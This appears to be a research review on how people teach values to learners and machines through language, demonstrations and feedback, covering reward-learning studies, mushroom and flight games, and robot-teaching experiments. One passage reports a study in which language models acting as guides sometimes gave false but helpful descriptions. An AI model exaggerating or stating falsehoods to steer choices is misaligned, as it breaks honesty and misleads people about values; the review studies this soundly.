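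Earlier studies disagree about whether speech teaches toolmaking better than gestures do. According to Lombao and colleagues, Morgan and colleagues (2015) compared five ways of learning to make simple stone flakes and found that gestures, and especially speech, worked better than learning without a teacher. But neither Ohnuma and colleagues, who taught a more elaborate technique, nor Putt and colleagues, who taught people to make handaxes, found an advantage of speech over gestures. Lombao and colleagues suggest that the learners in the handaxe study may have understood the spoken advice but lacked the practice to follow it. If so, learners can understand a spoken plan before they can carry it out, and a researcher who judges only the finished tool will miss what they understood.

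### Remembering a sequence of actions

Showing has a clearer advantage when people have to remember a short series of actions. Yang, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of input and output modality on following instructions*, had people listen to instructions, read them, or watch someone carry them out. Participants then either repeated the sequence aloud or performed it. An action counted as correct only if its movement, colour, shape and position in the sequence were all correct.

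People remembered more after watching than after listening or reading (p < .001 for both). In a second experiment, watching again worked better than listening, though the evidence was weaker (p = .034), and watching and listening at the same time was no better than watching alone (p = .80).

Watching helped more than listening, even for people who had to describe the actions in words. In the combined data, the advantage was about 1 standard deviation for those who repeated the sequence aloud and 0.6 for those who performed it. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from movements being easier to copy than sentences. Yang and colleagues suggest that seeing an action may automatically prompt the brain to represent how to perform it, which would give people another way to remember it.

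It makes sense that adding speech helped with the fish but not here. The demonstration already showed every action in order, so the words repeated what people could see. Seeing a pair of fish doesn't settle which feature matters, so speech can add that information.

### Why values are harder to show than actions

In the memory experiments, participants had to learn the demonstration itself, and they got full marks for reproducing it exactly. They didn't have to ask why the person had picked up one object before another. In the terms used for telling, each sequence was an instruction for what to do in one situation, not a description of what is valuable in all of them.

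*Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* makes a similar distinction between showing someone how to perform a task and teaching a concept, such as a kind of plant. People in modern societies mainly teach concepts by using a word while pointing at something it applies to. This combines telling and showing, like the lessons that worked best for the fish.

In the collecting games, the learner already knew how to steer, so he learned nothing from the movement itself. He needed to know the reason for it. Sumers and colleagues also put him in a new level every round, so he couldn't succeed by copying. If they had used the same level in all ten rounds, he could have earned every point by retracing his teacher's path, without learning what made the objects good.

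## What do people say when they teach what is valuable?

Words can convey a whole reward function, but teachers often use them to convey less. A teacher might write "good job", "go left" or "pink squares are best". A learner can infer something about values from all three, but only the last states a value that holds everywhere.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, sort such messages by what they refer to.

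| Kind of message | Example from their game | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or blame | "Not a good move" | The objects he just collected were bad overall |
| Instruction | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner were worth more |
| Description | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Light-blue squares are worth collecting on any map |

Praise and blame are only as informative as the behaviour they follow. A learner who collects two pink squares and a yellow circle and then hears "good job" can't tell whether the circle helped, and learns nothing about the objects he left behind. An instruction works much like a demonstration, because the teacher points out better behaviour and leaves the learner to work out the reason. (Teachers who couldn't see colours and shapes in the earlier games also had to write about places on the screen.) In a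 description, the teacher names the valuable feature, so the learner can use the information wherever that feature turns up.

### What teachers wrote while they watched

Sumers and colleagues collected messages from 104 pairs who played ten rounds of a game much like the 2020 one. Every teacher wrote messages and could see both the shapes and their values.

Teachers praised or blamed the learner in 63% of the rounds, gave a description in 34% and gave an instruction in 6%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some rounds contained more than one kind of message. They are approximate because the program that sorted the messages made some mistakes.

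Instructions were probably rare because they were hard to write. The learner could collect objects in 124 combinations on each map, and naming the best combination takes more words than naming a good colour. An instruction also came too late for the learner to follow, since the next round had a new map.

Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as learners improved. On the sixth map, where learners scored badly, teachers went back to descriptions. This order makes sense because praise for good play can only confirm a rule the learner has already started to apply.

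Praise made up a large share of what teachers wrote, but it may have taught learners little. Both players saw the score after each round, so a learner who read "good job" usually already knew they had done well. Teachers may have written praise out of politeness or to keep their partners motivated.

### Turning tone into reward weights

Sumers and colleagues then built artificial learners that estimate a teacher's reward function from such messages. Two of these learners begin by measuring the tone of a message with a program designed for social media posts. They treat tone as a noisy report of value:

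tone = f·w + noise

Here w lists the reward weights the learner wants to know, and f lists how much of the message is about each feature. The entries of f add up to 1. They reflect the objects the learner just collected for praise or blame, and the objects in the corner the teacher mentioned for an instruction. For a description, they mark the features she named.

Suppose "good job" and "pink squares are good" both get a tone of 15, and each combination of colour and shape counts as one feature. The learner has just collected two pink squares and a yellow circle. The weights start at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5, as in the study.

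| Message | New weight of pink squares | New weight of yellow circles |
|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| "Pink squares are good" | 14.7 | 0 |

The praise leads the learner to value the yellow circle half as much as the squares, even if collecting it was a mistake. The learner will then probably keep collecting yellow circles until a later message corrects the estimate. The description avoids this error but leaves the weight of yellow circles at 0, so the learner still doesn't know whether to collect them.

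Sumers and colleagues call the learner that does only this "literal". Their "pragmatic" learner adds two rules of thumb. If the teacher names something without judging it, as in "pink circles", the learner assumes that the teacher means it is good. The learner also lowers the weights of all features that the teacher leaves out, assuming that a helpful teacher would have mentioned anything worth collecting.

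The third learner is a small neural network trained to predict reward weights from the human pairs' messages. It had trouble when teachers said something was bad, probably because they rarely did.

### How close did the artificial learners come to people?

For the main test, 148 new participants each taught one artificial learner over ten maps. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the highest possible score.

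| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human learners from the first study | 44.3% |

The two rules of thumb account for most of the gap between the literal learner and people. In an analysis that also included replays of the earlier human messages, the pragmatic learner scored 7.8 points higher than the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9).

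The similar scores don't show that the program interpreted the messages as well as people did, because the two were tested under different conditions. People could learn something about the objects' values from their scores, while the artificial learners had only the messages. But people also had to steer and remember what they had read, while a program could calculate the best set of objects and collect it without error.

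Sumers and colleagues also gave the learners one kind of message at a time, drawn at random from all the human pairs, and tested them on 100 other maps. The pragmatic learner reached 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and blame, and 31.7% with instructions. Instructions did badly partly because a learner told "top left would have been better" credits everything in that corner, including objects the teacher would have skipped. The literal learner reached only 40.6% with descriptions, which means the pragmatic learner gained a lot by treating what the teacher left unsaid as information.

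This 2020 system uses a hand-made list of colour words, and the researchers tuned its settings to the game. Its lasting contribution is the finding that people mix all three kinds of message when they can write whatever they want.

### One message for three choices

Instructions were awkward in that game, but they suit a learner who has to choose immediately from a few options. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues use mushroom picking to examine when a helpful person would give an instruction rather than a description.

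Suppose green is worth 2, blue 0 and red −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. A guide knows these values, and a learner who doesn't will pick one mushroom from each of three patches.

| Patch | Options and their values |
|---|---|
| First | Green spotted (3), green striped (1), red spotted (−1) |
| Second | Blue spotted (1), green solid (2), red striped (−3) |
| Third | Blue spotted (1), red solid (−2), blue striped (−1) |

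The guide can send one message before the first choice. A literal learner infers nothing beyond her words. If she says "take the green spotted one", he does so and gets 3. That mushroom doesn't appear in the other two patches, so he picks at random there, which yields 0 on average in the second patch and −0.67 in the third. His expected total is 2.33.

If she says "green is worth 2", he can't tell which of the two green mushrooms in the first patch is better, so he averages 2 points, the mean of 3 and 1. He then takes the green mushroom in the second patch for another 2. The third patch has nothing green, so he picks at random and averages −0.67. His expected total is 3.33. The instruction is therefore one point better on the first choice, but the description is one point better over all three.

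### How far ahead the guide looks

In the example, the guide could have looked up all three patches. Usually she knows only the current one, so Sumers and colleagues have her consider the average over all future patches. They define the usefulness of a message u as:

U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

H is the horizon, the number of choices the learner will make after hearing the message. U_present is the reward he can expect from the current patch, and U_future is the average reward he can expect from a patch nobody has seen yet. At H = 1 only U_present counts, and as H grows U_future comes to dominate. The guide picks each message u with a probability proportional to e^(β·U(u)), where β sets how reliably she picks the most useful one.

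Nine kinds of mushroom make 84 possible patches of three different kinds. Across all 84, a literal learner can expect an average of 0.75 per patch from "take the green spotted one" and about 1.29 from "green is worth 2". Combining these averages with the values for the first patch (3 and 2) gives the following usefulness for each horizon.

| Horizon (H) | "Take the green spotted one" | "Green is worth 2" |
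|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

A guide with only these two messages would switch to the description at a horizon of three. In the simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), speakers who could choose any possible message used only descriptions when the horizon was longer than two.

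The number of options also matters. With three mushrooms, a guide can often find a description that fits only the best one, so descriptions do nearly as well as instructions even at H = 1. Such a description is harder to find when the patch has more mushrooms, but an instruction can always single out the best one.

### Getting more from an instruction

When the green spotted mushroom is missing, a pragmatic learner can avoid picking at random by asking why the guide chose it over the others in the first patch. She passed over a green striped one, so spotted must be worth more than striped. She also passed over a red spotted one, so green must be worth more than red.

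Suppose he knows that each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2 and at first considers all five values equally likely. If one weight is larger than another, the larger one is 1 on average and the smaller one −1. He now expects green and spotted to be worth 1 each, red and striped −1 each, and blue and solid 0.

In the second patch, he therefore expects 1 from both the blue spotted and the green solid mushroom, so he picks either one and gets 1.5 on average. In the third patch, he takes the blue spotted mushroom and gets 1.

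| Message and learner | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the green spotted one", literal | 3 | 0 | −0.67 | 2.33 |
| "Green is worth 2", literal | 2 | 2 | −0.67 | 3.33 |
| "Take the green spotted one", pragmatic | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Best possible choices | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The learner would have gained the same information by watching the guide pick the mushroom herself. Either way, how much he learns depends on what else was in the patch. If the alternatives had been blue solid and red striped, he couldn't have told whether the colour or the spots mattered.

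In general, the pragmatic learner applies Bayes' rule to the guide's choice of message:

P(w | u, s) ∝ P_guide(u | w, s, H) × P(w)

Here w is a possible set of weights and s is the patch they can both see. The reasoning follows *inverse reward design*, in which a machine treats the reward function it receives as evidence about the one its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) already compares the designer to a speaker whose words need interpreting.

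A learner who assumes the wrong horizon H in the formula can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a patch contains only red mushrooms, and the guide says "take the red spotted one" because it is the least bad. A learner who thinks the guide is giving advice for many future patches may conclude that red spotted mushrooms are good in general. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, pragmatic learners who assumed too long a horizon did worse than literal ones.

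A safer learner infers the horizon together with the weights:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P_guide(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

This works because guides with different horizons tend to say different things. An instruction suggests that the guide is thinking about the current patch, so the learner shouldn't generalize too far from the instruction, whereas a description suggests that she is thinking further ahead.

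### What people said as mushroom guides

To test the model of the guide, Sumers and colleagues asked people to advise tourists. Each tourist would pick a mushroom from a patch the participant could see, then from zero, one or three more patches the participant couldn't see. Participants chose "the most helpful utterance" from menus with nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, and could look up every mushroom's value at any time. After excluding 20 people who failed the checks, the researchers had 2,772 messages from 99 guides, who each advised 28 tourists.

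The messages included 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. Participants preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. Their choices changed a lot between one patch and two (p < .001) but much less between two and four (p = .04). Only six participants used the same kind of message throughout.

The researchers then gave the messages to simulated learners. The table shows the learners' average reward per new patch, where picking at random gives 0 and always picking the best mushroom gives 1.75. It also shows their regret over the 25 choices they went on to make while learning from the results. Regret is the total points they lost compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

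| Simulated learner | Reward per new patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The learner that inferred the horizon did slightly better on immediate reward than the learner that knew it, and slightly worse on regret. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the learner that knew the horizon assumed people would follow the theory more closely than they did. The difference is only 0.01 points per patch, so in practice a learner loses almost nothing by having to infer the horizon.

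The whole gain from pragmatic reasoning came from instructions. With an inferred horizon, pragmatic reasoning raised the reward from an instruction by 0.42 points per patch but lowered the reward from a description by 0.07. It helps more with instructions because a literal learner can't use an instruction when the named mushroom is absent.

Learners can also follow instructions too faithfully. In 57% of cases, the instruction named a mushroom that was not the best of all nine kinds, often because the best one wasn't in the patch. A literal learner who has heard "take the solid green one" keeps taking it even after finding evidence that spotted green ones are worth more.

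These results are good evidence about what people say, at least when they choose from a list of options, but weaker evidence about how people listen, because no human tourist received the advice. Real guides can also say more than one thing, and "take the green spotted one, because green is best" would have removed most of the dilemma.

### Would a helpful guide exaggerate?

The pragmatic learner did worse on descriptions because it expected guides to misstate values. The model guide is designed only to maximize the learner's reward, and exaggeration can raise it. For example, suppose a patch has three blue mushrooms: one spotted (worth 1), one solid (0) and one striped (−1). The simulated learners choose with some randomness, so a learner that hears "spotted is worth 1" takes the spotted mushroom about 91% of the time, compared with 99.5% if it hears "spotted is worth 2".

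People's descriptions were nearly always true, even where a false one would have earned the tourist more. The pragmatic learner didn't account for this, so when given the description that spotted was worth 1, it also assigned a high probability to a value of 2.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, propose a speaker who cares about what the listener believes as well as what he does. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, use a simple version:

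U = λ × U_helpful + (1 − λ) × U_honest

U_helpful is the reward the listener can expect in the current patch. U_honest is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. In the patch of blue mushrooms, the exaggeration raises U_helpful by about 0.13 and lowers U_honest by 2, so a speaker prefers it only if λ is above roughly 0.94, which means she cares very little about the truth.

Liu and colleagues had seven language models play the guide. Each chose one of thirty descriptions, some of them false, to give a tourist facing three mushrooms. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth and were usually helpful. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, most made more false statements, and more of those falsehoods were helpful. In their written reasoning, the weaker models focused on helping the tourist, which may have led them to neglect whether the description was true.

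Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to exaggerate usefully, which matters when people learn values from a machine's advice. A person who trusts "spotted is worth 2" may choose the right mushroom today and then overvalue spots in a later patch.

### When one sentence is both an instruction and a description

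The mushroom guides had to choose between two menus, but an ordinary sentence often both says what to do and shows what the speaker values. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." She is saying which flight to book. If that flight is also the most expensive, calling it "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive one" suggests that the airline matters more to her than the high price. Her choice alone might have suggested instead that she likes expensive flights.

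To study such sentences, Lin and colleagues paired people as customers and assistants. The customer received made-up preferences, with a weight between −1 and 1 for each of eight features, such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. She saw three flights and described the one she wanted. Each later round had three new flights, and the assistant could either choose for her or ask for another description. A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20, so the scoring rewarded explaining preferences that would still apply later.

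The researchers collected 2,568 messages. Some applied to only one set of flights, such as "i like the flight that is $64", and others listed several likes and dislikes. Many were in between, such as "one stop that is short", which picks out a flight but also suggests what the customer generally prefers.

Their model of the customer mixes two reasons for saying something:

P(u | w, s) = α × P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w)

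P_action is the probability that she would say u to get the best flight in the current set s, and P_reward is the probability that she would say it to describe her preferences w. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5, so both reasons count equally. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to infer her weights from her messages, as the pragmatic mushroom picker does.

They tested three versions on 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

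| What the assistant learns from | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the customer meant | 52.8% |
| Only how she described her preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

For comparison, an assistant that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would get 60.2%. Using both the description and the flight the customer meant has a reliable advantage (p < .05), but it gains only 1.3 points over the description alone. The test games were the 91 with the highest scores, so their customers probably explained themselves unusually well.

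With only one or two messages, the customers' descriptions mattered most because customers usually mentioned what they cared about most. Later messages often repeated the same preferences, but each new flight choice revealed a little more about everything else, including how customers traded one feature off against another. After five or more messages, using both the descriptions and the choices was clearly better than using the descriptions alone. A learner may therefore get the large weights from what someone says and the finer trade-offs from what she chooses, much as the stripes that were "more thick than tilted" were easier to learn from examples.

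It is hard to know how far to generalize from a single sentence. If a customer says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", she may like JetBlue in general, or may have named the airline only because two of the flights were cheap. An assistant that knew which source to trust in each round would have reached 62.9%, so the fixed half-and-half mixture left some information unused.

### From hand-built listeners to language models

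All of these systems needed a restricted set of messages or a model trained for one game. Language models largely removed that need. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) let a user either describe the behaviour she wanted or give a few examples of it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then judged whether a second program was behaving that way, and the program learned from those judgements. In all three tasks, programs trained this way matched the user's goals better than programs whose reward functions were learned conventionally from labelled examples.

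Here the language model acts as a judge, and nobody has to calculate reward weights. This is convenient but makes it harder to check what value the system assigns to things. A listener that keeps an explicit list of weights can report that its weight for blue mushrooms is uncertain.

The computer players in the video-game study by Colas and colleagues represent their beliefs explicitly, and the language model only estimates how well a message fits those beliefs. The model of the guide does the same job in the mushroom game, except that the messages there come from a fixed menu of 25.

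Recent work does not clearly show how well language models make such inferences on their own. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares three models with an ideal assistant that recommends flights over five rounds and updates its beliefs about the user after each round. The evidence in each round appears to be the user's choice among three flights, so the task is closer to learning from showing than from telling.

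*PragReST* (2026) presents a method for training language models to understand implied meanings. It cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models struggled to do this. Those studies concern conversation in general, not rewards, and the strongest current models may do better.

The mushroom messages and flight conversations are public, so researchers can give them to a current language model and see how often it picks the best option in a new set. New messages based on new random preferences would be safer, because the model may have seen the published ones during training. The test should also include instructions such as "take the red spotted one" from a patch where every mushroom is bad. A model that concludes from this that red spotted mushrooms are good has missed why the speaker gave the instruction.

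## When free to choose, do people tell, show or do both?

In the main experiments that compare telling with showing, the researchers decided which channel each teacher used. Sumers and colleagues gave every pair either messages or replays, and Moskvichev had teachers prepare a lesson of each kind. Their results show how well each channel works, but not which one people choose when they are free to.

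The evidence on how people choose to teach is much thinner. It comes mostly from small studies in which people taught a real or simulated robot, usually a procedure rather than a reward function. Most people mixed several ways of teaching, and their styles differed a lot. But few of these studies offered both free language and full demonstrations, so they don't establish whether people prefer telling or showing.

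### Weighing understanding against effort

The standard model of such choices comes from the rational speech act framework, in which a speaker picks a message by predicting how a listener will interpret it. A message is worth more if the learner is likely to understand it, and less if it takes effort to produce:

U(m) = ln P(the learner understands m) − C(m)

Here m is a message, either a sentence or a demonstration, and C(m) is its cost. The natural logarithm, ln, is 0 if the learner is certain to understand and falls without limit as his chance of understanding approaches zero. The teacher picks each message with a probability proportional to e^U(m). If all messages have the same cost, this is Shafto and colleagues' rule for teachers who choose examples, with α = 1.

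Suppose a sentence costs 1.0 and a demonstration costs 0.2. These costs and the chances below are made up for illustration.

| Rule and channel | Chance that the learner understands | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, telling | 95% | 1.0 | −1.05 |
| Simple rule, showing | 90% | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| Complex rule, telling | 85% | 1.0 | −1.16 |
| Complex rule, showing | 30% | 0.2 | −1.40 |

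A teacher who always picks the option with the higher utility will show the simple rule and tell the complex one. If she instead picks each option with probability proportional to e^U, where U is its utility, she shows the simple rule about 68% of the time and tells the complex one about 56% of the time.

Given how much more effort telling takes here, it is worthwhile only if the learner is at least e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely to understand the sentence as the demonstration. This is impossible if he would understand the demonstration more than 45% of the time. A teacher may therefore show a rule even when she knows that telling would teach it better, so people's choices are poor evidence of which method teaches better.

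She also has to guess how well the learner will understand. Suppose she thinks he has a 60% chance of learning the complex rule from a demonstration, when the true chance is 30%. Showing now seems to have a utility of −0.71, so she picks it over telling. This mistake is plausible, since demonstrators in the collecting games found the task easy while their learners found it hard.

The model can also account for when a teacher does both. If the costs add up, a sentence with a demonstration costs 1.2, so its utility can't exceed −1.2 even if the learner is certain to understand, which is worse than telling the complex rule alone. But if the teacher counts understanding three times as heavily, telling alone has a utility of −1.49. If the combination gives the learner a 95% chance of understanding, its utility is −1.35, so she does both.

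Sometimes the best choice is not to teach. If the learner has an even chance of working out the simple rule alone, not teaching has a utility of −0.69, which is better than telling him. Burdett, Dean and Ronfard (2017), in *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture*, argue that spontaneous teaching is fairly rare partly because it takes time and effort. In an experiment they describe, 35 children had 150 minutes with a puzzle box and were free to teach each other, but the researchers recorded only 23 instances of teaching.

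Burdett and colleagues report that three- and four-year-olds mostly demonstrate when they teach, while five-year-olds explain. This may be because children find it easier to produce sentences as their language improves.

### Speech and gesture in a building task

Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, studied how people divide instructions between speech and gesture, and how this changes as partners get to know a task. In their first study, conducted online with typed messages only, an instructor in each of 49 pairs described scenes of two block towers for a builder to reproduce. The scenes reused the same three towers. Over four rounds, references to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per scene, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. An instructor who began by describing the position of each block could eventually write "upside down U one spot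 from left".

The researchers then brought 20 pairs of people into the lab. The partners sat in separate rooms and wore headsets that added virtual objects to their view. The instructor saw a virtual tower of three blocks and recorded a message with her voice and hands. The builder replayed it, seeing her virtual hands over his own table, and built the tower from Lego. After each step, the instructor received a photograph of his work and could send a correction.

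Each pair built three towers in each of four rounds. One looked like a C, one like an L, and the third was a three-dimensional shape the researchers called a tree. The shapes stayed the same, but their position and orientation changed each round.

The instructor's gestures were not full demonstrations. In a full demonstration, she would have built the tower while her partner watched, and he could then have copied it. Here she could only point to a place on the grid, trace the outline of a C or pretend to place a block, and the builder had to work out what the movement stood for, often with the help of her words. The task was also to build a particular tower, not to learn what is valuable. The study therefore shows how people trade off words and gestures, but not whether they would rather explain a reward function or act it out.

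Builders' success rate rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the fourth, and instructors used about 25 fewer words per tower with each round. They did this partly by developing shared names. In the first round, they typically described the blocks and named the whole shape near the end, but in later rounds they gave the name early. The names varied between pairs. Some called the C an "alligator" or "crocodile", and more people called the tree a "T" or a "cross" than a tree.

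Instructors came to express this shorthand mainly in speech. They spent 12% of their time talking about whole towers in the first round and 27% in the last (p = .015). The share of time they spent on gestures for whole towers didn't change significantly. They seem to have used gestures early on to establish what a name meant, and could then often rely on the name alone.

### When do people repeat themselves with their hands?

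Maeda and colleagues sorted the information in the first and last rounds by how speech and gesture worked together. An instructor could give the same information in both, use a gesture to complete vague words such as "here", or use words alone.

At first, instructors gave the same information in both words and gestures for 81% of the time they spent on the position of single blocks and 84% of the time on orientation. They did this less by the last round, but the changes in how they divided the information between words and gestures could be due to chance (p = .085 for position and .20 for orientation).

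The pattern was reversed for whole towers. At first, instructors named a tower without always saying where it should go. By the last round, they more often gave its position in both words and gestures, a statistically significant change (p = .0009). The shape was familiar by then but the position was new each time, so it makes sense that they put the extra effort into conveying the position.

Instructors differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. For the position of single blocks, eight of the 20 instructors shifted towards vague words with gestures, while four shifted towards words alone. For orientation, eight shifted towards vague words with gestures, but only five of them also did so for position. One instructor shifted towards words for position and towards gestures for orientation, so these don't look like fixed personal styles. Five instructors started to duplicate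 orientation more. Maeda and colleagues suggest this is because turning a hand takes less effort than reaching across the grid to point at a place.

### How well did the model fit?

Maeda and colleagues extended the standard model to two channels:

U = β_i × ln P(the builder understands) − β_u × C_u − β_h × C_h

C_u is the cost of the words and C_h the cost of the gesture. The three β values set how heavily the instructor weighs understanding, words and gestures. For a longer message, the model adds up these terms over the message's steps. The researchers assigned a cost of 0.1 to each word and 0.6 to pointing, so "on the top left of the grid" has the same cost, 0.7, as "here" with a pointing gesture.

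They fitted the weights separately to the first and last rounds of the two groups that had moved in different directions on block position. The last three rows of the table multiply the costs by these weights.

| | First round | Last round, group moving to words | Last round, group moving to gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on words (β_u) | 20.25 | 6.17 | 21.01 |
| Weight on gestures (β_h) | 9.23 | 10.15 | 3.09 |
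| Cost of "on the top left of the grid" | 14.2 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Cost of "here" with pointing | 7.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Cost of the full phrase with pointing | 19.7 | 10.4 | 16.6 |

In the last round, the full phrase has a lower penalty weight than "here" with pointing for the group that moved to words, and a higher one for the other group. With these weights, simulated instructors closely matched the observed shares of the three kinds of message.

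This is a weak test of the model. The three shares add up to 100%, so each set contains only two independent numbers. The researchers fitted four settings to the first round and two to each group's last round, which gave the model a lot of flexibility to match the data. They also grouped people by how their behaviour had changed, and did not test the fitted model on new people. The results show only that changing costs could have produced the two patterns. A separate simulation did reproduce the general move towards shorter instructions as partners learned names for the towers.

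### What people choose when they teach robots

*Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Peralta and colleagues, 2011) came closest to giving adults a free choice between telling and showing. In its first pilot study, six people taught a character in a virtual world to build a wall that would hide it from view. They could type whatever they liked, move around and handle the blocks themselves. They believed the character was a computer program, but another person was controlling it.

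The teachers used several methods, often in quick succession. Sometimes they gave the student step-by-step instructions, and sometimes they did the task themselves and asked the student to watch. They also defined terms, corrected mistakes and explained the reasons for a step. Some described the purpose of the lesson before demonstrating. The pilot shows that people combine telling and showing, but not which they use more, because Kaochar and colleagues didn't report how often the teachers used each method.

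The second pilot suggests that the choice depends on how the learner responds. Five people typed instructions to a small robot that had to find a "treasure" among coloured blocks. When it couldn't reply, they mostly walked it through the task, as if writing a program. When it could give a few stock replies, they asked more questions and tested what it knew. They also gave more complex instructions after it succeeded and simpler ones after it failed.

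In the main study, 12 people taught a simulated aircraft to find cargo boats and measure their radiation. They taught through an interface that let them demonstrate a procedure with a series of commands, label objects as examples, or give feedback with happy and frowning faces. Most combined these methods, but two only demonstrated procedures. They used demonstrations and examples about equally throughout the lesson, but gave 62.5% of their feedback in the last of three phases and only 7.5% in the first. Labelled examples count as showing here, so most of these choices were between kinds of showing.

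In *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011), Kaochar and colleagues gave 44 people several ways to teach a simulated robot and again found that teaching styles varied considerably. They recommended that interfaces let people teach in one way and refine the lesson in others, according to *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning* (Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan, 2021). In *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft* (2017), 18 school-aged players also mixed channels. They tried to interact with and teach a character in nine main ways, four through the game controls and five through typed language.

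Some people avoid demonstrations when they have easier options. In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) had people with no experience of the robot teach its arm to play minigolf. One group of 15 could only say which of two strokes they preferred. Another group of 18 could also mark strokes to imitate or avoid, change the arm's speed, control how much it experimented, return to an earlier stroke, or move the arm by hand to demonstrate. The second group hardly used demonstrations. The researchers counted only two and excluded them from the analysis of preferences. But the researchers' own way of teaching the task in fewer than 20 strokes included demonstrations. Neither group could teach in words, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have preferred to explain.

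### Are people happier with words or demonstrations?

In the minigolf study, people with more options were more satisfied, averaging 4.17 out of 5 compared with 3.31 (p = .022). Their robots also hit the ball into the hole more often, with a median of 26.5 successes in 80 strokes compared with 5. Their satisfaction may therefore have come as much from the robot's success as from being able to choose.

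Tyshka and Louie compared telling and showing more directly in *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots*. In their study, 14 adults taught a robot to be a hotel concierge, once by explaining the job aloud while the robot asked questions, and once by acting out conversations with a researcher who played the guest. Everyone had to use both methods, so the study measures which one people preferred after trying both, not which they would have chosen first.

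| | Telling | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it | 5 | 9 |
| Perceived workload | 55.5% | 46.8% |
| Trust in the robot | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| Appropriate actions by the robot | 47.6% | 39.3% |
| Appropriate actions, ignoring speech recognition errors | 54.5% | 60.8% |

The differences in workload and trust could be due to chance (p = .15 and .11), and so could the preference for showing. If people were equally likely to prefer either method, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time.

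Eight of those who preferred showing said it was easier. Those who preferred telling mostly said they could see what the robot had learned or correct what it had misheard. Nine people across both groups said telling was harder to learn.

Each method had its own typical mistakes. Teachers who acted out a conversation often forgot to include a guest who said no to checking in. Those who explained the job didn't make this mistake because the robot asked them what to do if a guest said no. But some of them accidentally made one service depend on another, so the robot would give hotel information only after a guest had asked about checking in. Others got stuck trying to correct a single phrase, and one tried seven times.

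Much of the effort of telling therefore came from this robot's limited ability to understand speech. Tyshka and Louie used language models that are far weaker than current ones. A robot that understood speech better would make telling easier without making demonstrations harder, so the same people might choose differently.

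## Which form of feedback should a system that learns rewards ask for?

Designers can build a robot to accept sentences, demonstrations, answers to questions and pushes on its arm, and to ask for whichever would help most. To do this, the robot needs a common way to turn each kind of feedback into evidence about the reward.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating each piece of feedback as a choice that the person made from a set of options. The probability that she chooses option c is:

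P(c | r) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β·r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is a candidate reward function, and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for. The sum covers every option c′ she could have chosen. β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If one of two options is worth a point more than the other, she picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from her choice.

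The formula stays the same for every channel. Only the options and their meanings change.

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths the robot offered | The path she picked |
| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | The path she showed |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the arm | The robot's path, bent by her push |
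| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far, followed by standing still |
| Sentence | Every sentence she might have said | All the paths that fit the sentence |

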